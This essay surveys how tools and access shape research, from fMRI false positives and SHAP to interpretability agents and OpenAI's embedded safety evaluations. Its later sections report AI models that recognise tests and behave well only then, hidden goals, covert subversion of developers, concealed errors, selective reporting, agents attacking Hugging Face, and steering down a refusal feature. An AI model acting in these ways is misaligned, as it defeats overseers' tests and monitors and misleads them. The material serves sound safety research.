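The three most common analysis programs in brain imaging, SPM, FSL and AFNI, came from universities and public institutes and were largely free. Researchers could read how they worked, yet many relied for years on a test that gave too many false positives.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in the blood. A scan divides the brain into small boxes called voxels. If a scan has 100,000 voxels and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, noise alone will make about 5,000 look active. Researchers therefore often look for clusters. Their software marks every voxel that passes a threshold, such as p = 0.01, which noise alone would pass in 1 in 100 voxels. It then uses a formula to test whether a group of neighbouring marked voxels is too big to be noise.

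The formula depends on how similar the noise is in nearby voxels, because noise that rises and falls together over a wide area forms large clusters on its own. The standard formula modeled this similarity as a bell-shaped curve that fades quickly with distance, and applied the same smoothness to the whole brain. In real scans, the similarity fades more slowly, and some regions are smoother than others.

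Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the programs on scans in which there was nothing to find. They took public scans of 499 healthy people resting in scanners in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. The task schedule was made up, so any response the programs found was a false alarm. In other tests, they compared random groups of healthy people with each other. RealKM's *2016's top 100 journal articles* (2017) reports 1,000 random analyses for each of 192 combinations of settings, repeated for three approaches to thresholds and five tools from the three packages, which makes 2,880,000 analyses.

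A test that worked correctly would have found at least one false cluster in 5% of analyses. In a blog post accompanying NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols puts the rate at 50% or more with a voxel threshold of 0.01. With a stricter threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still almost always above 5%. Many commentators focused on a figure of 70%, which came from settings that few studies use. BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable* gives 10 to 20% as more typical of the common tests of which brain regions respond to a task.

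The researchers also tried a permutation test, which doesn't need the formula. To compare two groups of people, the program shuffles who belongs to which group thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the real comparison counts only if it is bigger than 95% of the recorded ones. Because this threshold comes from the scans themselves, the test doesn't have to assume a particular shape for the noise. Its false alarm rate was close to the correct 5% for comparisons between two groups, but sometimes too high for a single group. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, later traced those excess false alarms to artefacts in the scans, including signals from a large vein, and removed the excess by cleaning the data.

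The psychologist Scott Slotnick objected that resting brains are active, so scans of them are not a fair stand-in for pure noise. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017), using scans from people who had done a real task. They randomly split a group of similar people, compared the halves, and found the same rate of false alarms. In 2018 they also tried more realistic made-up tasks and got essentially the same result.

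Their estimate of the damage held up less well. The 2016 paper implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies, and Nichols soon regretted the number. In the blog post, Nichols estimated that 80% of those papers contained original data, 59% of these corrected for making many tests, 79% of the corrected ones used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

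The journal at first declined to print a correction because the error was one of interpretation, but it later agreed. In 2018 the team estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers were affected. Even those papers may be right, because a strong effect would survive a better test. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests. Anyone could have spotted that by reading the papers, without looking inside the software.

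Nichols's data break down 480 papers by program, from a survey of work published in 2010 and 2011. Of the 68 papers that used FSL, 53 (78%) had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM (9%). Eklund and colleagues identify 0.01 as FSL's default. Laboratories may have had other reasons for choosing both a program and a threshold. But if many FSL users kept the default, they were relying most heavily on an assumption that few of them had examined.

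Openness helped researchers find and fix the error, although it didn't prevent it. The test needed a large public collection of scans, which had not existed when the methods were new. Eklund's team then published its own code, and other groups reproduced and extended the results. AFNI's developers added a more realistic noise curve and a permutation test. Old studies were harder to correct because few laboratories had archived the data needed to redo the analysis.

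### SHAP and the people who used it

Brain researchers were using software from their own field, but SHAP, a free package released in the late 2010s, brought explanations of AI models to data scientists who had mostly never studied interpretability. It divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, without using the internal activations that SAEs and linear probes analyze.

Suppose a model estimates the chance that someone earns more than $50,000. With no information about the person, the estimate is 20%. It is 30% with only their age, 40% with only their education, and 70% with both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 20. Education adds 20 or 40, so it gets 30. The two credits add up to the full rise from 20% to 70%. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order, usually with a shortcut because there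 are so many orders.

The calculation depends on a choice that the final chart doesn't show. Most models can't run with an input missing, so to estimate what the model would do with age alone, the software has to fill in a value for education. It might take values from other people in the data, and using a different set of people can change how much credit each input gets for the same prediction.

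SHAP makes a second simplification when it ranks inputs for the whole model. It averages the size of each input's credit across all people, ignoring whether the credit was positive or negative. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings "makeshift", because the method was designed to explain single predictions. An input that shifts everyone's estimate by 1 point scores 1, while an input that shifts only one person in 100, but by 50 points, scores 0.5. The second input therefore ranks lower, although anyone looking for rare but serious behaviour would want to see it first.

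In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues examined whether data scientists understood the output of such tools. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a trained model and US census data with planted faults. Five used SHAP. The other six used InterpretML, a free toolkit that offers many explanation methods through one interface (*InterpretML*, 2019). The toolkit supplied a model simple enough to plot as one curve per input.

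The researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, as software might do when an age is missing. The model's predictions therefore spiked at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants treated this as suspicious or confusing. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

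Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others, but found the explanations just as reasonable and were about as willing to deploy it. Although all participants had access to a tutorial, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score meant in a chart for one prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the other two kinds of chart.

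Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". People may trust a paid product as much, or more, but the study didn't test any. Its conditions were also artificial. Participants worked with unfamiliar data, most had less than an hour of practice, and nothing was at stake. They understood InterpretML's charts better than SHAP's, but this result calls for a little caution because InterpretML comes from Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked.

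*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) had more encouraging results. In interviews with ten practitioners, most successfully used a new explanation tool to answer questions about a model, though they still struggled with some of the background concepts. The researchers, who had built the tool and so knew what a tutorial should teach, concluded that even experienced users need a good one.

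Cloud providers have since built SHAP into their machine-learning services, so customers can get a chart without installing anything. This probably brought SHAP to more people, but it is hard to tell how many, because it was already a popular free package and none of these studies compares cloud customers with people who installed it themselves. SHAP's history is therefore weak evidence about the effects of selling a tool, though it is good evidence about the effects of packaging one.

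*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant finding for the choice of research questions. The researchers watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore records of the Titanic's passengers with SHAP available. Experts usually started with a guess about the data and used SHAP, if at all, to check it. Novices started with SHAP's charts. The researchers write that novices "adapt their exploration to what SHAP can reveal". Unlike the experts, they did not check the data with other techniques.

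This is direct evidence that an explanation tool can guide what people investigate. But it comes from a single session with a small group, and the researchers had given the participants SHAP and a tutorial. Novices might have explored more widely on their own projects.

The experts' caution didn't always help them. Several couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its values and sensibly went back to writing their own code, since they couldn't check the method. But several also blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished these from problems with SHAP itself. On a quiz at the end, novices scored 81% and experts 74%. With so few people, that gap could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the novices' trust hurt their performance.

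Many people no longer work the way either study required, and a growing number now use a language model to read charts for them. Naqvi and colleagues had to replace their first round of recruits, most of whom knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions.

### Agents that choose the experiments

A SHAP user decides what to analyse and what the chart means. An interpretability agent, such as the one in Goodfire's Silico, can take over those decisions. Goodfire says its agent "learns over time".

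Barez and colleagues describe how such an agent could search for a gender bias that a model's output doesn't mention. The agent trains a linear probe to check whether the model's internal activity contains information about gender. If it does, the agent steers the model with the probe to test whether the model uses that information. The agent also finds the best layer and tokens for the test. A person doing this by hand would have to make each of these choices knowingly.

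| Decision the agent makes | How it could go wrong | What a user would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the question into an experiment | The experiment tests something narrower than the question | The exact prompts and labels, and which result would have meant "no" |
| Choose the method, layer and tokens | The agent keeps the combination that gives the most striking result | Every combination it tried, with its result |
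| Decide when to stop | It settles on the first explanation that fits | The rival explanations it tested |
| Select what to report | It leaves out failed experiments | A complete log, including abandoned runs |
| Put the result into words | "Found none" becomes "there are none" | How much of the model it examined |

The first decision most directly affects which questions get studied. A safety researcher might ask whether a model deceives its users. The agent has to turn this into a test it can run, such as whether a linear probe can separate 200 honest answers from 200 false ones. If the probe separates them perfectly, the researcher may believe that the larger question has been answered. Naqvi's novices adapted their questions to what SHAP could display. An agent could do the same for the user, who would notice only by reading the experiment's design.

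Hiding failed attempts makes a false alarm seem less likely than it is. Suppose the model has no gender bias, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the agent tries 20 combinations of layer and token, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A user who sees only the test that found bias will think the chance is 5%. Brain researchers face the same problem when they test many voxels in a scan, but they know how many they tested.

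People also try several analyses and publish the one that worked, but an agent can try far more of them overnight. Barez and colleagues cite research in which language models reported positive results selectively or shaped their explanations to suit the user. They also warn that a single model can repeat a systematic error across every feature it explains. Running the same agent again would not expose that error, but using a different language model or method might.

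Stopping an analysis too early can mislead even careful specialists. Barez and colleagues describe an example. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained what small networks had learned about group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team found that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered them. Later researchers could improve on the earlier work because they could examine the same kind of network themselves, whereas a customer who receives only an agent's conclusion has much less to examine.

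Barez and colleagues recommend having human experts check a random sample of an agent's explanations, for instance 5%, without telling them which ones other tests have flagged. This is a good way to estimate how often the agent is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain about five of them. But the sample has a 95% chance of missing any particular mistake, including one that matters for safety. Barez and colleagues therefore add other checks, such as planting features designed to fool the agent and testing whether it falls for them.

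They also want reports to describe what the analysis covered. An agent that examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to deception and finds nothing alarming could still miss a feature that contributes to deception despite its harmless label. The report should then claim only that the agent found no problem among those 1,000.

Another useful comparison is with an agent that can't look inside the model. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, activation oracles gave agents no clear advantage over asking the model questions and studying its answers. A customer who pays to have a model's internals inspected would want to know whether the inspection contributed anything to the result.

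Agents could also make research easier to check. A program can easily record every prompt, setting and failed run, while people forget or don't bother, as happened with the missing brain-imaging data. An agent can also apply the same procedure to thousands of features, whereas Edward's nine colleagues could not agree on how to do a plasmid prep. If the agent learns over time, its log should include a version number, since the same request may later lead to a different experiment.

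It is unclear from Goodfire's public description how much of this record Silico's customers can see. A vendor may be reluctant to reveal a log from which competitors could learn its methods. But customers who bring their own model can check a surprising result by repeating the experiment on that model with free tools, an option Affymetrix's first customers lacked. Outside safety researchers who read about the result can do the same only if they also have access to the model.

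## Which models and features a user is allowed to inspect

Researchers with a good tool that they fully understand may still be unable to study a question because someone else controls access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their strongest models private. Even when a model's weights are open, the vendor of a hosted tool chooses which layers and features its customers can inspect. A contract may limit what researchers can publish, and the vendor can close the service before they finish.

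### Mice that came with conditions

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two kinds of genetically engineered mice that biologists badly wanted. The OncoMouse carries a gene that makes it prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let biologists delete a chosen gene in only one tissue, such as the liver. University scientists could get these mice, but DuPont restricted how they shared them with colleagues and wanted rights over commercial products that came from the research. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that let academics use and share the mice on much easier terms.

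In *Of Mice and Academics*, a 2009 working paper, Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues treated these agreements as a natural experiment, because the NIH agreements covered some engineered mice and not others. They linked the mice to the scientific papers that described them, then followed the later research that built on those papers. Suppose annual citations rise from 10 to 15 for a mouse under an agreement, and from 10 to 12 for a similar mouse without one. The second mouse suggests that 2 of the 5 extra citations would have come anyway, so the comparison attributes the other 3 to the agreement.

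Follow-on research increased significantly after the agreements. A substantial rise in work that explored more diverse directions drove the increase. Murray and colleagues conclude that restrictions on a research tool can reduce both the number and the variety of experiments that follow from a single idea.

Speculative work might suffer most. A laboratory planning a long series of experiments could deal with DuPont's conditions once and spread the effort over many papers, but someone with an odd idea that had a one in ten chance of working might not have thought the effort worthwhile.

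The mouse study bears more directly on commercial influence than the studies of chemical probes and Kinect, because the mice stayed the same and only the owner's terms changed. But a paper can cite a mouse without using it. Cre-lox was also a fairly new technique, so research with it might have spread faster than research with older kinds of mice even if DuPont had not changed its terms. And the agreements relaxed several conditions at once, so it is hard to say which one mattered. An equivalent test in AI would need a developer to open up a model it had kept closed while similar models stayed closed.

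### Why so many papers study weak models

Researchers can already inspect open-weight models without asking permission, but many choose ones that are far from the best available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024), which introduces free software for experiments on model internals, compares the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers from a recent review of interpretability research. The comparison uses scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Only a few studied a model that reached 70%.

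Closed weights kept outsiders from studying the internals of GPT-4, but they can't explain why these researchers also passed over better models that they could have downloaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason.

The hardware requirements make that plausible. Each parameter of a model usually takes two bytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, or two of the 80-gigabyte chips that well-equipped laboratories use. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte, or at least 14 such chips spread over several machines. The researcher then has to fit the experiment into software that splits the model among the chips. Someone on the team has to know how to do this, so money alone isn't enough.

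Some researchers may simply prefer small models. A person testing a new method might want a model that others have already examined, so that there is something to compare the results with, and a complete explanation of a small network may be more informative than a vague one of a large network. The survey counted models and did not ask anyone why they had chosen them. It also took its papers from one review, whose authors had their own reasons for including them. (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were launching a service for studying very large models, so they had some interest in finding a gap.)

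The 40% cutoff is also out of date. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two models in Goodfire's Ember, scores well above it and fits on a single chip. A researcher could therefore have moved out of the weak group by downloading a newer small model, without spending more on computing or getting closer to the best models. If someone repeated the count today with the same cutoff, the share of papers on weak models would probably fall sharply, but the gap between the studied models and the best closed models might be just as large.

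A commercial service can help with cost and engineering. Ember let someone with only a laptop steer a 70-billion-parameter model, which probably widened the range of questions that person could study. But Ember had only two models at launch, so it didn't help researchers who wanted to compare several model families or study Claude.

### The features that Goodfire removed from Ember

Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features related to harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and "malicious behaviors", according to *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. The company also monitored and filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could request access by email to study the removed features, and Goodfire promised to evaluate the requests carefully.

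The argument for the filter is that steering can make a model either safer or more dangerous. A researcher can turn down a feature that represents malicious code, but a criminal can turn it up. Ember also made steering easy for people without much expertise. Goodfire explained at the launch that Ember's Auto Steer function found suitable features and strengths from a short prompt. And because the model ran on Goodfire's computers, the company itself would have been producing any harmful text.

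The filter probably prevented less harm than this suggests, because anyone could download the same Llama models. A person with some technical skill could retrain one to drop its safety training, or train a new SAE and find the missing features in it. The filter still had some use, because many more people lacked the skill or patience to do this.

Goodfire's jailbreak demonstration relied on turning up the model's refusal feature. Turning the same feature down would presumably make the model more willing to help with harmful requests, so Goodfire could not have removed every dangerous control without losing one of its best safety demonstrations. Filtering the model's output was probably a better protection here than removing features.

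The removed categories cover much of what a safety researcher would want to study. If a user searches the catalogue for a feature related to sabotage and finds nothing, the SAE may never have learned one, the feature may have a misleading label, or Goodfire may have hidden it. These explanations lead to very different conclusions about the model. The user can't tell which is right, because Goodfire's page names the removed categories but doesn't list the removed features or say how many there are.

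The filter could also make SAEs look worse than they are. A researcher who used Ember's visible features to build a detector for dangerous requests might get poor results because Goodfire had removed the features that would have worked best, and wrongly blame SAEs.

A vendor could reduce these drawbacks by keeping each restricted feature's name in the catalogue and disabling only the control that changes it. Researchers would then know which features were restricted. The vendor could also let them see when a restricted feature is active. An attacker could use this to keep rewording a request until the model's "dangerous request" feature stopped activating, but that risk seems smaller than the risk of letting anybody turn up a feature for malicious behaviour.

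Goodfire's offer of access by request also helped, though how much depends on the wait. Suppose a study of a hidden feature has a value of 10 and a 0.3 chance of success, and would take 6 months. By the earlier formula, it scores 10 × 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. A study using only visible features has a value of 8 and is otherwise the same, so it scores 0.4. Now suppose the vendor takes 2 months to answer each request and grants half of them. A researcher who does nothing else while waiting spends an average of 2 + (0.5 × 6) = 5 months. The expected value is 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the score for the hidden feature falls to 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3, and the researcher chooses the study of visible features instead.

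If the researcher can do other work during those two months, the expected time is only 3 months and the score goes back to 0.5. In this example, the delay changes the order of the two studies but the risk of refusal doesn't, because someone whose request fails never spends the 6 months. Established groups usually have other work to do, but a student on a three-month fellowship may not, and may also be less confident about asking.

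Goodfire's restriction resembled the problem with DuPont's mice but was much milder, because its users could leave and rebuild what they needed from public models. That took computing power and skills, though, and many had come to Ember so they wouldn't need either.

### A service that lasted 14 months

By April 2025, four months after launching Ember, Goodfire had added a note to its announcement, calling the two Llama models "an early application" and describing Ember as a general platform for many kinds of model. The company withdrew the public API and demo in February 2026.

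Users of the larger model could move to Neuronpedia's copy of the SAE, but they had to rewrite their code. To repeat an old experiment exactly, they would also have had to check that the labels and steering strengths still meant the same thing. Users of the smaller model could still download its SAE, but without Ember's labels.

The chance that a service will close affects long studies far more than short ones. If a service has a 5% chance of closing in any given month, a three-month study has an 86% chance of finishing before the service closes (0.95³), and a two-year study has a 29% chance (0.95²⁴). A sensible researcher who knows this will use a hosted tool for quick experiments but not build a doctoral thesis on it. So even a vendor that gives everybody complete access can draw work toward questions answerable within a few months. Downloaded models and SAEs remain usable after a service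 closes.

Ember let many people inspect a few models chosen by Goodfire. Its successor, Silico, is open to a smaller number of approved customers, who can inspect their own models. This is better for a biotechnology company with an unusual model, but a graduate student who would have briefly tried Ember out of curiosity probably never gets to use Silico.

### Getting inside OpenAI

Outside vendors need OpenAI's consent to offer access to the internals of its private models. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

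Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders wanted more access. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint shortly before release (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training). That would not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before customers get it, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. And some risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

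OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, so it had gone further than the practice Apollo criticises. But testers can't tell from an early checkpoint whether anyone reads the alerts from the company's monitors. Research on open-weight models has a similar gap, because developers usually release only the finished version, and researchers need earlier checkpoints to find out when an unwanted behaviour first appeared in training.

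OpenAI also set conditions for safety assessors in September, when it published four priority areas and seven principles, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The conditions included time for OpenAI to fix problems before findings were published. This kind of delay is normal in computer security, where it keeps attackers from using a flaw before it is fixed. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

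On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the company's description of each role. Two of the organisations also published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Announced arrangements |
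|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs, using Goodfire's platform to analyse model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication along the way |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a preliminary agreement covers a second assessment, of monitoring |
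| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Apollo's staff will try to check four assigned claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Claims like these can turn out to be false, which makes it harder for an assessor to write an inconclusive report.

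Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can also use some of their own tools on the models. They can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

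### What assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two limits. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. If OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% from a stronger internal one, the public would learn only the first, less worrying number.

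Somebody outside OpenAI's management would still see the second number, because the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some authority over the company, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. This doesn't help a researcher elsewhere who could have tested the same weakness in another developer's models.

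Apollo accepted similar terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

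These terms protect real interests, since a full description of how OpenAI monitors its models could help competitors or someone trying to evade the monitors. But readers can't easily judge a conclusion after OpenAI has removed the evidence for it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction only partly makes up for this.

Publication rules may also influence what people choose to study. An academic whose career depends on papers has little reason to spend six weeks on an internal model if the results must stay unpublished, and might instead spend them on a released model that matters less for safety. An organisation such as Transluce has more reason to do the internal work, because advising the board's committee is useful to it even without a paper.

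### Is this employee-like access?

Critics compared the announcement with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing."

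Informal conversation with a developer's engineers matters as well as technical access, because an outsider with every checkpoint might spend a month finding a problem that an engineer could have mentioned. Interviews with approved employees are a poor substitute if the employees with doubts haven't been approved.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says it has more access than outside evaluators have generally had, but not access comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

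A narrow scope may keep some assessors from answering their questions. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale think this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

Suppose a model's training has ten stages, and it learned to hide its mistakes in one of them, but nobody knows which. An assessor who sees only one stage has a 10% chance of having the right one. If the assessor finds nothing, the chance that the bad stage is somewhere else has hardly changed, yet a headline could easily present this as a clean result for the whole model. An assessor with such narrow access can still show convincingly that a model is harmful, but not that it is safe.

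### The commercial assessor

Of the four roles, only Goodfire's is built around a model's internals, and its audience is the least public. In the description quoted by Mowshowitz, the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", but also notes a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's acquisition approach because Goodfire thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

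METR and Transluce are both nonprofits. METR looks for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and Transluce examines whether OpenAI's tests are any good. Either could conclude that OpenAI is doing something badly, and the company has agreed that outsiders will hear about Transluce's conclusions. Transluce is not accepting payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and a workspace. Free computing is still a benefit, but losing it would threaten Transluce less than losing a large contract would threaten a vendor.

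Apollo partly fits both sides of this comparison. Its website offers a product, Watcher, alongside its work on monitoring and governance, but its assignment with OpenAI looks much more like METR's and Transluce's than like Goodfire's. A company with a product to sell can evidently take on a public assessment if the terms provide for one.

Goodfire's arrangement could be the most useful of the four for making OpenAI's next model safer. A researcher who finds a fault during training can tell the engineers that afternoon, and they may be able to fix it before the run ends. Transluce's report will take six weeks, plus the time OpenAI needs to review it. People who help find and repair a fault also tend to understand it better than people who only count how often it appears.

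Private access to a model puts outside researchers at a disadvantage. If Goodfire finds in an OpenAI model that a certain kind of training reward teaches models to conceal errors, OpenAI can correct its training immediately, while other developers have to wait for whatever Goodfire publishes. Outsiders also can't check the finding without the model. Over several years, private access could leave the best evidence about the internals of leading models with developers and their contractors, while academics keep studying smaller models that they can download.

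The difference may not be due to Goodfire being a business. OpenAI had a say in the scope of every assessment and may have wanted one group to concentrate on debugging. Interpretability methods may also currently be more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a model has none, in which case a nonprofit with the same tools might have received the same assignment. Four organisations in one pilot are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

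Transluce has promised to publish what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the other three did the same, their lists would show which questions researchers wanted to study but couldn't, information that is missing from the history of Ember.

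## Safety questions that current tools reach and those they miss

Some safety questions would stay unanswered even if an assessor had every checkpoint, every log and permission to publish, because nobody has a tool that can answer them. If products influence what researchers study, they should draw researchers most toward questions that have both a working tool and a paying customer. The table sorts five questions by those two criteria. Its last column is a guess based on who would benefit from the answer.

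| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What current tools show | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model leak personal data or invent facts? | Labelled leaks and falsehoods, with a count of misses and false alarms on new conversations | Linear probes catch many cases cheaply | Companies that run chat products |
| Does the model recognise a test? | An internal sign of recognition, and a change in behaviour when researchers suppress it | Anthropic found both in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AI developers, who need their tests to mean something |
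| Can anyone rule out a hidden goal? | A search with a known and very low miss rate | Tools can find some goals that researchers planted, but can't show that no goal exists | Perhaps regulators or insurers; a developer may prefer not to know |
| What caused a behaviour in training? | Checkpoints, training data, and a repeat run without the suspected cause | Methods exist for linking behaviour to training data, but outsiders rarely get the data | The developer, usually after an accident |
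| What arises only among many interacting agents? | Complete message logs, and repeat runs with some agents or channels removed | Most tools read one model's activity at a time | Companies that run agents in large numbers |

Leaks and invented facts are the easiest of these to check. A probe may detect signs that a model is making something up, but it can miss a wrong date that the model learned from its training text, because the model's activity may look the same as it does for a correct date. Finding that error requires checking the date against a reference book.

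### Recognising a test

One of interpretability's better results concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. Such a model may behave well only while the test lasts, which sounds like a problem that would defeat most tools. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% its output mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested.

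Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the model's activity that might carry this suspicion. Some were simple, such as the difference between the model's activity on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and its activity on one announcing a real scenario. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. Steering away from some of them also brought back the bad actions in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

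If the model's true rate of bad actions had been 8%, a run of 100 scenarios would have produced no bad actions only about once in 4,000 runs (0.92¹⁰⁰), so the original zero wasn't luck. But the 8 or 9% is the highest result from several settings, and picking the highest result tends to exaggerate the rate.

The experiment is good evidence that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show why. Anthropic thinks recognition mostly reminded the model of its principles, and notes that even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, at about 11%. But a model that was scheming to pass the test could produce similar numbers.

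A newer tool can detect when a model recognizes something without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of networks that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The tool works a little like an SAE, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of features.

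Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and some of the tool's descriptions mentioned a test when the model's output didn't. The tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

Anthropic staff produced both results, working on models whose parameters nobody else has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained versions for popular open-weight models, so outsiders can now study the question for free, though not on Claude. Vendors may therefore have little to sell here except convenience.

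### Why an empty search proves little

Suppose a model has a hidden goal. To find it, researchers need the goal to leave a trace on the prompts they try (say with a chance of 0.8), in a layer they examine (0.9), in a form their tool picks up (0.7), and with a label or description that somebody recognises (0.7). Multiplying these gives a 35% chance of finding it.

Suppose also that the researchers start out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden goal, and that their search raises a false alarm for 1% of models without one. If the search finds something, the chance that the model has a hidden goal becomes

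0.1 × 0.35 ÷ (0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 80%

If the search finds nothing, it becomes

0.1 × 0.65 ÷ (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 7%

The same search raises the estimate from 10% to 80% if it finds a suspicious feature, but lowers it only to 7% if it finds nothing. A positive result is also easier to check than a negative one, because it gives researchers a feature they can steer to see what changes.

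A better search would make an empty result more informative. If it caught 95% of hidden goals, finding nothing would lower the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 0.6%. But somebody has to establish the 95%, and the obvious way is to plant goals in practice models and count how many the search finds. Even finding 20 out of 20 wouldn't be conclusive, because a search that catches only 86% would do that about one time in twenty.

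On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers deliberately misaligned, agents using natural language autoencoders beat the alternatives and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is encouraging, but it only helps estimate how often the agents miss a planted problem. A goal that nobody planted may leave a fainter or different trace.

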